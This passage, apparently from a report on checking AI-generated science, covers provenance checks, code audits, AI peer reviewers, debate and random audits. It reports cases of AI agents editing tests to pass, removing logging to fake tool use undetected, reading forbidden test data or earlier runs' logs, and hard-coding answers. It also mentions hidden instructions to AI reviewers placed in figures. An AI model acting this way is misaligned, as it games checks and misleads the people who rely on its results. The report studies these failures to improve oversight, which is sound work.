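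Zhou also tried seven other models as the reviewer. The eight models stopped between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects and rejected between 0 and 40 of the 69 other changes. The models that caught the most defects also rejected the most changes that were sound. For tools that many later analyses will use, the strict reviewer is probably worth using despite these mistaken rejections. If 10% of new tools were defective, about 7% of the accepted tools would be defective with the automatic checks alone, compared with about 0.4% with GPT-5.6 Sol as the reviewer.

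The reviewing agent may do worse on new defects. Eleven of the planted defects came from objections it had raised in earlier work, so the test may contain too few of the kinds it tends to overlook. Its verdicts also varied between runs. It missed only one defect, and it rejected that defect in another run.

### Traced numbers that misled

Numbers from a faulty tool can still be traced to code and data. In one case, a human-written function in the trusted code left out one of IXPE's three detectors. The checks on new tools did not cover this function, and a human eventually reported the fault.

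The pipeline's reproduction of Cygnus X-1 also had a problem. It had to reproduce 14 quantities from *Polarized x-rays constrain the disk-jet geometry* (Krawczynski and colleagues, 2022). Four were angles and ten concerned the polarisation degree, the percentage of the X-ray light that is polarised. All 14 agreed with the published values to within three standard errors, but all ten polarisation-degree quantities were lower than the published ones. For May 2022, the pipeline got 3.37 ± 0.20%, about 2.3 standard errors below the published 4.01 ± 0.20%.

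Three standard errors is a lenient limit for this comparison. The standard error of the gap, √(0.20² + 0.20²) or about 0.28, is calculated as if the two analyses had independent random errors. But both used the same observations, so they should share much of their random error, which should make the gap smaller than it would be with independent errors.

The pipeline reported that its values were systematically low but did not find the cause. A related project, also involving Zhou, traced the difference to the weights given to each detected X-ray. Repeating the analysis would not have revealed the cause, since six further runs with different combinations of models all gave low values. Provenance helps here because a checker who can see which weights a tool used can rerun it with others.

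In a survey of several black holes, the pipeline did not detect that two observations made a trend look stronger than it was. It compared the polarisation degree with hardness, a measure of how much of a source's X-ray light is at high energies, and found a correlation of 0.947 across 24 observations. Two of these were of a source heavily absorbed by gas in front of it. Such gas absorbs mainly low-energy X-rays, which makes the source look harder than it is, and the two observations fell at the far end of the trend. When the pipeline tested three sources separately, the correlation held in two and was not significant in the third.

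A number can also be wrong before the analysis begins. In *ASTRA*, White (2026) gave ordinary AI agents an incorrect theoretical value for the equilibrium of gas filaments in space, and they used it in all six runs. Zhou's validator would accept such a value if it appeared in the human's request. White's own system had a similar error planted in its stored knowledge and corrected it by rederiving the value from the equations.

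### Real numbers from the wrong run

Zhou's validator checks that a number appears in the cited output, but not that the agent took it from the right place in that output. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) found that such mix-ups are common. They hand-labelled 256 numbers in papers that AI agents had written about open problems in the computational and physical sciences. About four in five of the unsupported numbers did exist in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run.

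A program that only checked whether a number appeared somewhere in the files accepted 87–95% of these misattributed numbers. Zhou's validator should accept fewer, because it searches only the outputs that the report cites.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a stricter program that compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around matching values in the result files. It then repeats the search with ten slightly different numbers, which for 0.4583 would range from 0.4573 to 0.4593. If any of these decoys matches as well as the reported number, the match may be a coincidence, and the program does not certify the claim. One agent reported a result of 0.1000, which appeared 24 times in its files, but the program did not certify it because the closest match was a configuration setting.

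Human annotators agreed with 78 of the 85 certifications (92%). But the program certified only about 23% of all claims, and most of the rest were also traceable. Checkers should therefore treat an uncertified number as unchecked, not as false. An AI model given the same evidence recognised more of the traceable numbers but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

### Comparing papers with their code

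Google's Science One, an experimental AI scientist, records the evidence for each claim while it works. Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, define what the evidence has to be for four types of claim:

| Type of claim | Required evidence |
|---|---|
| Citation | A real publication that fits the description of it |
| Number | A recorded output, such as a line in a log |
| Method | Code that carries out the described method |
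| Conclusion | Other supported claims from which it follows |

Meng and Pfister (2026), in *Science One Framework*, add that the evidence linked to a claim must also support it. Science One therefore attaches a source to each factual claim as it writes, compares the two, and rewrites or removes claims that go beyond their sources. In 15 papers, 627 of 639 numbers (98.1%) matched the cited log line to within 5%, and most of the other 12 were false alarms.

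Meng and colleagues then audited 75 papers, 15 from each of five AI scientists. All the papers were about computer-systems problems for which a fixed program scores each solution.

| Result of the audit | Science One | Four other systems |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the code gave the reported score | 12 of 12 papers | 5 to 11 of 12 |
| Code broke the rules of the task | 0 of 15 papers | 0 to 10 of 15 |
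| Reference did not exist | 0 of 337 references | 0% to 21% |
| Paper described the method in the code | 14 of 15 papers | 3 to 12 of 15 |

The comparison favours Science One because the same team designed the system and the audit around the same requirements. The team also had to adapt the other systems to these tasks, and most of the worst system's rule violations came from its poor fit with them. The individual failures are more informative than the ranking. One paper reported a score of 25.39, which the system had taken from a side experiment, while the submitted program scored 22.79. Another paper reported a score within about 3% of the correct one but described an algorithm that was not in the code.

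The audit also missed a fault in Science One's own work. One of its programs, which had to rearrange a data table, raised its score by putting values under the wrong column names. The scoring program did not check for this. Only one of five AI judges flagged it, so it did not count as a violation. The score was traceable and reproducible, but the program had not done the task properly.

In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) present ReAgent, a system that first reads a paper's code and then runs it. They tested it on 96 machine-learning projects produced by another AI system. Running the code gave the reported numbers in 33 projects, but in eight of those the code did not match the paper. Running the code could not reveal these mismatches, but reading it revealed seven of them.

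ReAgent's verdicts matched human auditors' on both questions for 70.8% of the projects, compared with 35.4% for OpenAI's Codex using the same underlying model. Judging by ReAgent's accuracy figures, about 16 of its 39 warnings about mismatched code were wrong, so a person still needs to check each one.

### How much logs and code help

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much harder flaws are to find without these records. They checked machine-learning projects by two AI scientist systems for four flaws: unsuitable benchmarks, data leakage, misuse of performance measures, and selective reporting of the best results. For each flaw, they collected 200 projects, half with the flaw, and asked an AI model which projects had it.

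| | Paper only | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 51.4% | 74.0% |
| Flawed projects detected | 47.0% | 78.3% |
| Sound projects wrongly flagged | 44.3% | 30.0% |

With only the paper, the model did about as well as a coin toss. With full records, detection of leakage improved most, from 45.5% to 80.0% correct. But Luo and colleagues had inserted the leakage by hand into the code and logs, so the papers may have contained no sign of it. Even with full records, the model's warnings would often be wrong if flaws were rare. For example, if 10% of projects had a given flaw, only about 22% of the warnings would be correct.

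Queen and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer models and tested whether the organisation of the records matters. They took 50 claims from an AI scientist's work on variable stars, altered 25 of them to exaggerate the results, and asked GPT-5.6 Sol to find the altered ones. The model scored 0.965 with the organised records of DiscoveryAgent, the researchers' own system, and 0.268 with the report alone, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed errors and false alarms.

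GPT-5.6 Sol did worse with the records of Kosmos and of an ordinary coding agent. For example, Kosmos's data covered 44.3% of the stars in one colour band, but the altered report gave 58.7%. Only three of six audits caught this error, because the relevant summary referred to another file for the correct value.

Human checkers also did better in a small experiment when they had full records and an AI agent to search them. Eight people had an hour each to find planted errors in an AI-written paper. Four had only the paper and code, and one of the 21 problems they reported was a planted error. The other four also had the records and the agent, and 14 of the 33 problems they reported were planted errors. The experiment does not separate the effect of the records from that of the agent.

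During one of these sessions, the agent found that DiscoveryAgent had downloaded test data it was not supposed to see, and identified the round of work in which this happened. Queen and colleagues reran the work from the last state saved before the download instead of discarding the whole project.

### What an AI scientist should submit

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require logs and code with every paper by an AI scientist. This is a sensible minimum, but a large volume of logs may be of little use. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) suggests testing whether software can answer common audit questions from the records, such as which run produced any given number in the manuscript or which result made an agent change its plan.

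To pass such a test, an AI scientist would need to submit:

- the exact place in an output file where each reported number appears, and the data, settings and version of the code that produced it
- the code, data, trained models and random seeds, so that a checker can rerun the analysis on a clean computer
- a log of every analysis, including abandoned ones, from software that the agent cannot edit
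- a list of everything it tried to measure but could not

Journals could use software to reject incomplete submissions before anyone spends time on them. Missing files are common. Shen and colleagues could not audit 92 of the 188 projects they started with, in 79 cases because a dataset or trained model was unavailable. In one of the projects they did audit, the file that should have contained a trained model was a web page. ReAgent got a score of 30.66 instead of the reported 32.24, and correctly attributed the difference to the missing model rather than to an error in the paper.

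Sometimes an AI scientist cannot share its data, for example because one team still has exclusive rights to a telescope's observations. It could then publish the hash of each data file, so that checkers can later confirm they have the same files. Until then, readers should treat numbers based on those files as unchecked.

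## AI systems as reviewers of AI results

Even with complete records, someone has to judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion. There are too few scientists to do this for every AI-generated finding, so an obvious proposal is to give the job to other AI systems. The argument for doing so has three premises:

- Finding an error in finished work is easier than avoiding it while doing the work.
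- AI reviews are so cheap that every finding can have several.
- AI reviewers will notice mistakes that the AI scientist missed.

If all three premises are true, AI systems could review the work of equally capable AI scientists. The last premise is needed because a reviewer that shares the AI scientist's mistaken belief will approve the mistake, even if the review takes little effort.

### Finding errors in finished papers

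The first premise is plausible because an author has to get every statement right, while a reviewer has to find only one that is wrong. A reader can notice that a table's percentages add up to 104 without knowing how to do the analysis. AI scientists also seem able to find errors, as they did in the self-reviews that Fei and colleagues examined.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) measured this ability on real papers. They planted 177 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 180 in 15 machine-learning papers. Some errors misreported a cited work, others changed a number or an equation, and the rest were general problems, such as an abstract that contradicted the results. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant. The table gives the share of errors that five of the twelve AI reviewers found in the astrophysics papers.

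| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence request | 4.4% | 13.3% | 2.4% | 26.7% | 11.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed instructions | 20.9% | 79.1% | 55.0% | 58.1% | 53.3% |
| The same, with tools (Claude Code) | 26.7% | 91.1% | 71.4% | 55.6% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 18.2% | 79.5% | 75.6% | 72.7% | 61.3% |
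| Skepthical, the researchers' own system | 46.7% | 80.0% | 73.8% | 82.2% | 70.6% |

The choice of model mattered most. Given the same one-sentence request for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors, about five times as many as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Instructions also mattered: Claude Code found only 28.8% with the one-sentence request, because it read the paper and replied without running any code. With detailed instructions, it wrote programs to check numbers and equations.

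But Claude Code never downloaded a cited paper, even though it could have. Skepthical has to download the paper before it judges a citation, which probably explains its lead on citation errors. It had no such lead in machine learning, where the models seem to know the literature better. Its overall lead is less certain, since GPT-5.5 with a shorter version of the instructions found 68.9%. In fields that models know less well, it would be sensible to require them to open the cited papers.

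Errors of omission are harder to find. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer caught 71, and all the reviewers together caught 93. The seven they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information. A reviewer can find a contradiction by comparing two statements, but to notice a gap it has to know what should be there.

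Reviewers also raise objections to sound work. Skepthical raised 106 objections to the astrophysics papers without planted errors, or about seven per paper. The AI judges and software that checked these objections found only 2.8% clearly false. Most papers have some real weaknesses, so a reviewer's objection is poor evidence that the main finding is wrong.

For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), Kim, Yoon and colleagues had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals. The scientists judged that 92.3% of the criticisms by each paper's best human reviewer were correct, compared with 81.9% to 86.2% for three AI reviewers that are now about a year old. But the AI reviewers' correct criticisms tended to be more important. The AI reviewers also often read the code, which one expert admitted rarely having time to do.

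Many of the AI reviewers' mistakes came from overlooking part of a paper. One paper used climate models from CMIP's sixth phase to project air pollution in China. Claude Opus 4.5 objected that these models underestimate the pollution and that the paper did not correct for this. The paper did include a correction, with an equation and several lines of explanation.

These experiments mostly concern text and run errors. The first premise is much weaker for world errors. A reviewer can object that hedge removal might explain the bird decline only if it knows that farmers removed hedges in the same districts, which the AI scientist did not know.

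### Reviewers that run the code

The largest trial of AI agents reviewing each other's research appeared in November 2026. In *A Society of AI Scientists*, Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues describe 936 agents that 35 laboratories ran over twelve weeks. The agents wrote 936 studies, mostly experiments on fairly small language models. One laboratory's agents also founded a journal.

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) reports that the journal's referees that saw only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. If half of all drafts were broken, such an objection would raise the probability that a draft was broken only from 50% to 11 / (11 + 10), or about 52%. Many of the corrected versions disclosed the weakness, and the agent that edited the journal wrote that text-only referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness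 from a hidden one".

Reading the code worked better. While the referees were offline for lack of credit, the editor examined the code of three submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. One program looked up the answers, one gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and one replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission and found leaked answers. Without them, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was no longer statistically significant, and the agent withdrew the paper.

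A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the submitted data. Of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major, 77 (49%) overturned the paper's headline conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones (20%). The labels were therefore useful for deciding what to run first, but running only the major criticisms would have missed about a quarter of those that overturned a conclusion. Several criticisms may have concerned the same paper, so these counts don't show how many papers were affected.

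This is the best evidence so far that AI review can work, but it comes from a field where experiments can be rerun quickly. At a week per run, testing 156 major criticisms of the merger simulation would take three years on one supercomputer.

The agents were worse at interpreting results. Of 552 abstracts that reported a null result, 68% treated the lack of a significant effect as proof that there was none. Suppose a study finds that insecticides reduce a bird population by 6%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 28% reduction to a 16% increase. The result is not significant, but a large harmful effect remains possible. Software could catch many such mistakes by requiring every null result to include the largest effect that the data allow.

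### What a cheap review costs

The second premise is true of writing the review. According to Maier, the agents' journal handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, less than four cents each. The newsletter Scalene reports that the organisers of the AI conference AAAI-26 generated reviews of nearly 23,000 submissions in one day.

Deciding which objections are right takes longer. The experts in Kim and colleagues' study spent 469 hours rating criticisms, some of them twice, or about seven minutes per rating. At seven objections per paper, an expert would need about 50 minutes to assess one AI review, and more than 8,000 hours, or between four and five years of full-time work, to assess reviews of 10,000 papers. Running the criticisms as code first would reduce this time, because experts could start with those that change the conclusion.

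Cheap reviews also make it easy for an AI scientist to revise a paper until a reviewer accepts it. Suppose a reviewer wrongly accepts a faulty paper one time in five. If each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of ten versions gets through is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

Researchers could also improve their chances of acceptance by choosing a lenient AI reviewer. *No. 032* (Torres, 2026), an issue of a newsletter on AI in science, mentions a preprint in which models' recommendations on the same papers varied by a factor of six. *No. 036* (Torres, 2026) reports cases in which researchers hid instructions to AI reviewers in published figures. A journal could defend itself by choosing the reviewer, limiting the number of attempts and keeping every rejected version.

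### How often models make the same mistake

An AI reviewer adds little if it tends to be wrong whenever the AI scientist is wrong. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), Hossain, Yousefi and Lim measured how often language models make the same errors when judging which of two answers is better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, averaged 92% accuracy on one dataset. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

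If each judge is wrong 8% of the time, the chance that a second judge is also wrong when the first one is wrong is

0.08 + 0.56 × (1 − 0.08) ≈ 60%

A second model would catch about 40% of the first one's mistakes. If the two models' errors were independent, it would catch 92%, the same as its accuracy. At four cents a review, the second model is still worth using.

Using models from different companies did little to reduce shared errors. The average error correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three versions of Gemini. Between leading models and small open models, it was only 0.07. Adding five small open models to a panel of six leading models doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models were wrong more often, and the enlarged panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude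 and Grok alone.

Models also tend to make the same errors on other tasks. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between three older models' forecasting errors, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Part of that correlation is unavoidable, because an event that surprises everyone gives every forecaster an error in the same direction.

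These results seem to conflict with Litvak's, in which several reviewers together found many more errors than the best one alone. This is partly because Litvak counted an error as found if any reviewer mentioned it, whereas a majority vote discards what only one reviewer noticed. Collecting every objection therefore makes better use of several AI reviewers than voting does, but it also collects their false alarms. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so someone still has to test the objections.

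AI reviewers make the same criticisms as each other more often than human reviewers do. Kim and colleagues compared pairs of criticisms of the same paper by different reviewers. Both criticisms made the same point in 21% of pairs from two AI reviewers, compared with about 3% of pairs from two humans. Replacing one of three human reviewers with an AI system would keep most of the variety in their criticisms, but replacing all three would lose much of it.

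None of these studies measured how often an AI reviewer shares an AI scientist's world errors, and the correlation could be even higher for those. A tool whose errors have a different source is probably a better safeguard than another language model. For example, a program that recomputes a total does not depend on what any model learned about farmland birds.

### Two AI systems argue and a judge decides

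Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed *debate* in 2018 as a way to review the work of AI systems more capable than the reviewer. Two equally capable AI systems defend opposing answers, and a human or weaker AI judge picks the winner. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, so that telling the truth is the winning strategy.

Suppose one system gives a false total for a million numbers, and the judge has time to check only a few. The opponent asks for the totals of the first and second halves. If these add up to the false total, at least one of them is false too. The opponent picks a false one and asks the system to split it again. After about 20 rounds they reach a single number, which the judge can look up.

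Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect debaters, a judge with limited computing time can settle any problem in a class called PSPACE. Without debaters, the same judge can check an answer that comes with a short proof, which covers a class called NP that is believed to be much smaller. PSPACE includes questions such as who can force a win in certain complicated board games. A full proof would have to cover every possible reply, but two perfect players can settle the question by playing one game in front of the judge.

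The proof requires a precisely stated question, debaters that always find the best move, and a judge who gets the last step right. Real debaters may fail to find the flaw in a long argument, even if they know the conclusion is false. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, describe later theoretical work on this problem, including a version of debate in which the honest side needs only a moderate amount of computation even if its opponent has vastly more. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites a theoretical result that a dishonest debater can win if the judge makes systematic errors.

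Experiments have had mixed results. Elasky and colleagues had a strong model solve programming or logic problems and argue for its solutions, while a weaker model judged whether each solution was correct. In one of two conditions, a critic also examined the solution and could agree or disagree. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points out of 100 in three of the five pairings of models, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions.

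In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. Where the critic helped, further rounds of argument added almost nothing. An AI scientist's operator could therefore get most of the benefit from a single critique if the judge can check the work and tests the critique.

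Carro and colleagues tested debate with human judges. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known topics in science and technology, and chose judges so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. This improvement is real but modest, since guessing would give 50%. Hearing from only one side did not help. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

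Weak judges may do better with a format that is less adversarial than debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement together. The weakest judges did about 6% better with this format than with debate, while stronger judges did about 3% worse.

### Disputes that end in an observation

Two AI systems could narrow some disputes about a simulation to a single step that a judge can check. Suppose one system defends the merger code's figure of 0.05 solar masses of ejected gas, and the other says the code contains a bug. A run with 10 million time steps and 100 million cells makes 10¹⁵ small updates. With saved results to compare, the systems could halve the disputed part about 50 times and arrive at one update of one cell, which the judge could recompute from the equations.

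If they disagree about how extremely dense matter responds to pressure, the same procedure instead leads to a question that the judge cannot settle without a measurement of matter at that density. More computing or argument cannot supply that measurement.

The same difficulty arises in the bird example, where one system names insecticides as the cause and the other names hedge removal. The debate might narrow the dispute to whether farmers in one district removed their hedges in 2004. The judge can check aerial photographs from that year if they exist. Otherwise, the judge has only two confident assertions and will probably favor whichever explanation seemed more plausible before the debate.

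Statistical evidence is also hard to break into decisive steps. No single bird count would refute the claim about insecticides, because every count is noisy and the evidence lies in the pattern across thousands of them. A judge could check the calculation that produced the pattern, one sum at a time. But the conclusion also assumes that no unrecorded cause contributed to the pattern, and that assumption cannot be broken into smaller parts that someone could look up.

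The experiments on debate have not tested open scientific questions. Elasky and colleagues used problems with answers that software could check, and say it is unknown whether their results extend to other kinds of problems. Carro and colleagues asked about facts that were already known. For an open scientific question, a judge should be allowed to answer "undecided", and the two debating systems should have to name an observation that would settle their dispute.

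## Which practices scale to an AI scientist

A check scales if it still works when AI scientists produce far more findings than people can read. Whether it does depends on four questions:

- How much human time does one more claim take?
- Are the check's errors independent of the AI scientist's?
- Does the check still work when an AI scientist optimises against it?
- Which errors can it find: text errors, run errors or world errors?

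Human time matters more than computing time because it is harder to buy more of it. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026) points out that an author works out an argument once, while every checker has to reconstruct it from the prose. It proposes that authors also publish a map linking their claims, evidence and assumptions, so that a checker can examine one link at a time.

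When ARIA tested Albert, runs that looked separate were not independent until ARIA isolated them, because agents sometimes tried to read the logs of earlier runs instead of doing new experiments.

An AI scientist can optimise against a check without intending to deceive, by keeping whatever changes lead to acceptance. Zhou describes two examples. In one, researchers gave models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that a correct program would fail. The strongest model still passed the tests in 54% of tasks, for example by editing them. In the other, an agent could rewrite its own code, and researchers scored it on how rarely it faked the use of a tool. The agent's code logged a marker whenever it really used a tool, and the researchers detected fakes by looking for copies of that marker. The agent removed the logging and got a perfect score while continuing to fake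 tool use.

The table applies the four questions to each practice.

| Practice | Human time for one more claim | Errors independent of the AI scientist's? | Works if the AI scientist optimises against it? | Errors it can find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance checks | Almost none: software compares numbers with files | Yes: the comparison needs no scientific judgement | Mostly, if the agent cannot edit the records | Run errors, such as invented numbers |
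| Reproduction with saved code | Almost none: software reruns the code | Partly: the rerun repeats any mistake in the method | Partly: it exposes typed-in results but not selective reporting | Run errors |
| Verification of code | Low, but someone has to check the equations | Mostly: exact solutions come from mathematics | Partly: an agent can tune its code to tests it knows | Run errors, including numerical errors |
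| Robustness tests | Low, but someone has to decide which analyses are reasonable | Partly: similar models overlook the same alternatives | Mostly, if someone else chooses the analyses | Results that depend on one choice |
| Known-answer tests | Low: one set of tests covers many claims | Yes, if the examiner uses different assumptions | Only if the system cannot recognise the tests | How often a system makes the planted kinds of error |
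| Intercomparison | Low, if all models use the same format | Often weak: models share code, data and assumptions | Mostly: the AI scientist does not control the other models | Errors that the models do not share |
| AI review, including debate | Minutes for each objection that a person has to assess | Weak: leading models make many of the same mistakes | Weak, if operators can resubmit until a reviewer accepts | Text and run errors |
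| Validation with existing data | Moderate: an expert has to set a standard for the intended use | Mostly, if the data played no part in building the model | Weak with public data, strong with withheld data | World errors within the tested range |
| Replication with new data | High: someone usually has to collect the data | Mostly, but the same hidden cause may recur | Strong, if the prediction came before the data | Chance findings and some world errors |
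| Human audit of a random sample | Hours for each audited claim, but the sample need not grow | Mostly, though people and models learn from the same literature | Strong, if the auditor picks the sample after submission | Text and run errors, and some world errors |

The practices that take the least human time mostly find run errors. Finding a world error usually requires data the AI scientist did not have, or a person who knows something that is not in the files.

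### Disputed verdicts

Reproduction is not rated higher, even though software can rerun saved code for any number of papers, because reproducing a paper's numbers does little to show that its interpretation is sound. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a reviewer reran five AI-written drafts and reproduced the reported numbers in all of them, but asked for major revisions to four. The main faults were in the interpretation. In one draft, the adjustment under test had very little to correct, so the finding that it made no difference was largely predictable. In another, the abstract led with the largest of four estimates.

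Reruns and comparisons of papers with their code may also find fewer errors as models improve. Alfaqeeh and colleagues analysed a benchmark in which 52% of these comparisons failed. The failure rate was 56–84% for six of the nine agents, but 28% for Claude Opus 5.5, 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-6 Astra. If this trend continues, a growing share of the remaining errors will be ones that a rerun cannot reveal.

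The low rating for AI review is more debatable. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for mathematical proofs that is designed to reject as many invalid proofs as possible while rejecting very few valid ones. A model first searches the whole proof for possible errors, then smaller and smaller parts. In a separate step, a model checks whether each suspected error is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof.

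Nie and colleagues compared their filter with repeated votes by the same model on whether a proof was valid. When each method could reject at most 5% of valid proofs, the filter passed 52% fewer invalid proofs to experts than voting did on competition problems, and 34% fewer on research problems. Adding more votes eventually stopped helping, because extra votes only give a more precise estimate of how often the model judges a proof valid. The filter also found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints it reviewed.

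This is good evidence for searching for errors in one step and judging each one in another. But a proof contains almost everything a reviewer needs to find its errors, whereas a paper on bird counts may contain no trace of the missing hedges.

AI reviewers may also favour AI-written work. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), a researcher and three AI assistants each wrote one-page proposals for eight projects. AI reviewers consistently scored the AI-written proposals higher than the researcher's, while human reviewers showed no such preference. Eight projects is a small sample, but the result is another reason not to let AI reviewers make the final decision.

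Another proposal is to use proof checkers in the empirical sciences. *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov, 2026) describes a system in which an agent writes down its assumptions and proves in Lean that its conclusion follows from them. A person then reads only the assumptions and the conclusion. The researchers tried two agents on four small problems, such as predicting when a cup of coffee would cool to 60°C, and both agents answered all four correctly. The proofs were 115 to 428 lines long, and a person had to read between 16 and 97 of those lines.

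That is a large reduction, but the number of lines is a poor measure of the work. The ecological problem, estimating the fish population in a simulated lake, required the most reading, and one agent's solution went through six rounds of human review. In the bird example, the assumption that there was no unrecorded cause would be about one line of Lean, but checking it might take years of fieldwork.

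Despite their high rating, new data are independent evidence only if their interpretation is also sound. White recounts that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, reported making 41 new compounds in 17 days. A later reanalysis concluded that none was new, because the software that interpreted the measurements had mistaken known materials for new ones.

Some claims may never get new data. David Hogg (2026), in *Why do we do astrophysics?*, cites the smallest Kepler planets with the longest orbits, which astronomers could hardly confirm without launching another mission like Kepler. Hogg adds that wrong results can survive for a long time in astrophysics because nobody builds anything that would fail if they were wrong. A wrong claim that insecticides reduce bird populations is more likely to come to light if a government bans the insecticides and the birds do not recover.

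### What a second check adds

No single practice does well on all four questions, so an operator has to combine several. Suppose AI scientists produce 1,000 findings, of which 200 are wrong, and a check stops 80% of the wrong findings and 10% of the right ones. It passes 40 wrong findings and 720 right ones, so 5.3% of the accepted findings are wrong.

The value of a second check of the same quality depends on whether it misses the same errors:

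| Checks | Wrong findings accepted | Right findings accepted | Share of accepted findings that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| One | 40 | 720 | 5.3% |
| Two, with independent errors | 8 | 648 | 1.2% |
| Two, with a correlation of 0.56 between their misses | 26 | 648 | 3.9% |
| Two, with all blind spots shared | 40 | 648 | 5.8% |

Hossain and colleagues measured the correlation of 0.56 between leading models on one dataset. In the last row, the second check rejects none of the 40 wrong findings but rejects a tenth of the right ones, so the share of accepted findings that are wrong rises slightly.

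Two checks are likely to share blind spots when they can find only the same kinds of error. For example, the first check's 80% success rate might mean that it catches all 160 text and run errors and none of the 40 world errors. Ten more checks of the same kind would then miss the same 40, even if a different company built each one. Adding a check that can find other kinds of error is therefore better than adding a second check of the same kind.

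The calculation also assumes one attempt per finding. If an operator can submit each finding three times and the attempts are independent, about 98 wrong findings will pass the single check instead of 40, and almost 11% of the accepted findings will be wrong.

The two independent checks reject 344 findings, of which 152 (44%) are correct. A rejected finding should therefore go back for repair or to a person rather than be recorded as false.

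How much human work remains also depends on how many of the findings are right in the first place. Nie and colleagues give a formula for the number of accepted findings that people must review for each right one among them:

1 + (1 − p)(1 − s) / [p(1 − f)]

Here p is the share of all findings that are right, s is the share of wrong findings that the check rejects, and f is the share of right findings that it rejects. In the example, p is 0.8 and people review about 1.06 findings for each right one. If AI scientists test mostly unlikely ideas and only 1% of their findings are right, people using the same check have to review 23 findings for each right one.

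### Random audits

Nobody would know from the automatic checks alone whether the share of wrong findings was 1% or 6%. To estimate it, experts can audit a random sample of accepted findings in detail. If they audit 60 and find no errors, the error rate is probably below about 5%, because a higher rate would produce such a clean sample less than 5% of the time:

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 4.6%

This result can show whether two checks are independent. If they are, and 1.2% of accepted findings are wrong, an audit of 60 of those findings has about a 48% chance of finding no errors. If the checks share all their blind spots, that chance is below 4%.

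Audits scale well because a sample of 60 gives about the same information whether the AI scientist has produced 1,000 findings or 100,000. At ten hours each, 60 audits take 600 hours. Someone has to audit a new sample when the operator changes the model or starts on a different kind of question, because the old sample gives little information about the new findings.

Auditing a sample of findings and detecting no errors is weak evidence that rare errors are absent. If one finding in 200 contains a serious mistake, a sample of 60 will include no such mistakes 74% of the time. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, experts would need to audit about 3,000 findings without detecting a mistake, which would take 30,000 hours. These figures also assume that auditors recognise every error. If they notice only half, 60 audits that detect no errors show only that the error rate is probably below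 about 10%, and auditors may notice far fewer than half of the worst errors.

Experts therefore also need to choose some findings to check based on what depends on them. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026) proposes that human checking focus on research that is uncertain, consequential or neglected. This would find more serious mistakes per hour than random audits, but it cannot provide an estimate of the overall error rate because the chosen findings are not typical. A sensible plan would reserve a fixed number of hours for random audits and use the rest to check findings that someone is about to rely on.

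### What remains open in the three examples

In the merger example, software can do most of the work of tracing the 0.05 solar mass figure, testing the code and estimating the numerical error. A physicist still has to confirm that the equations are the intended ones and that the tests resemble the conditions in a merger. This might take a few days.

To test the assumption about extremely dense matter, astronomers have to wait for a real merger close enough to measure well. Until then, the defensible claim is that the stated equations give about 0.05 solar masses.

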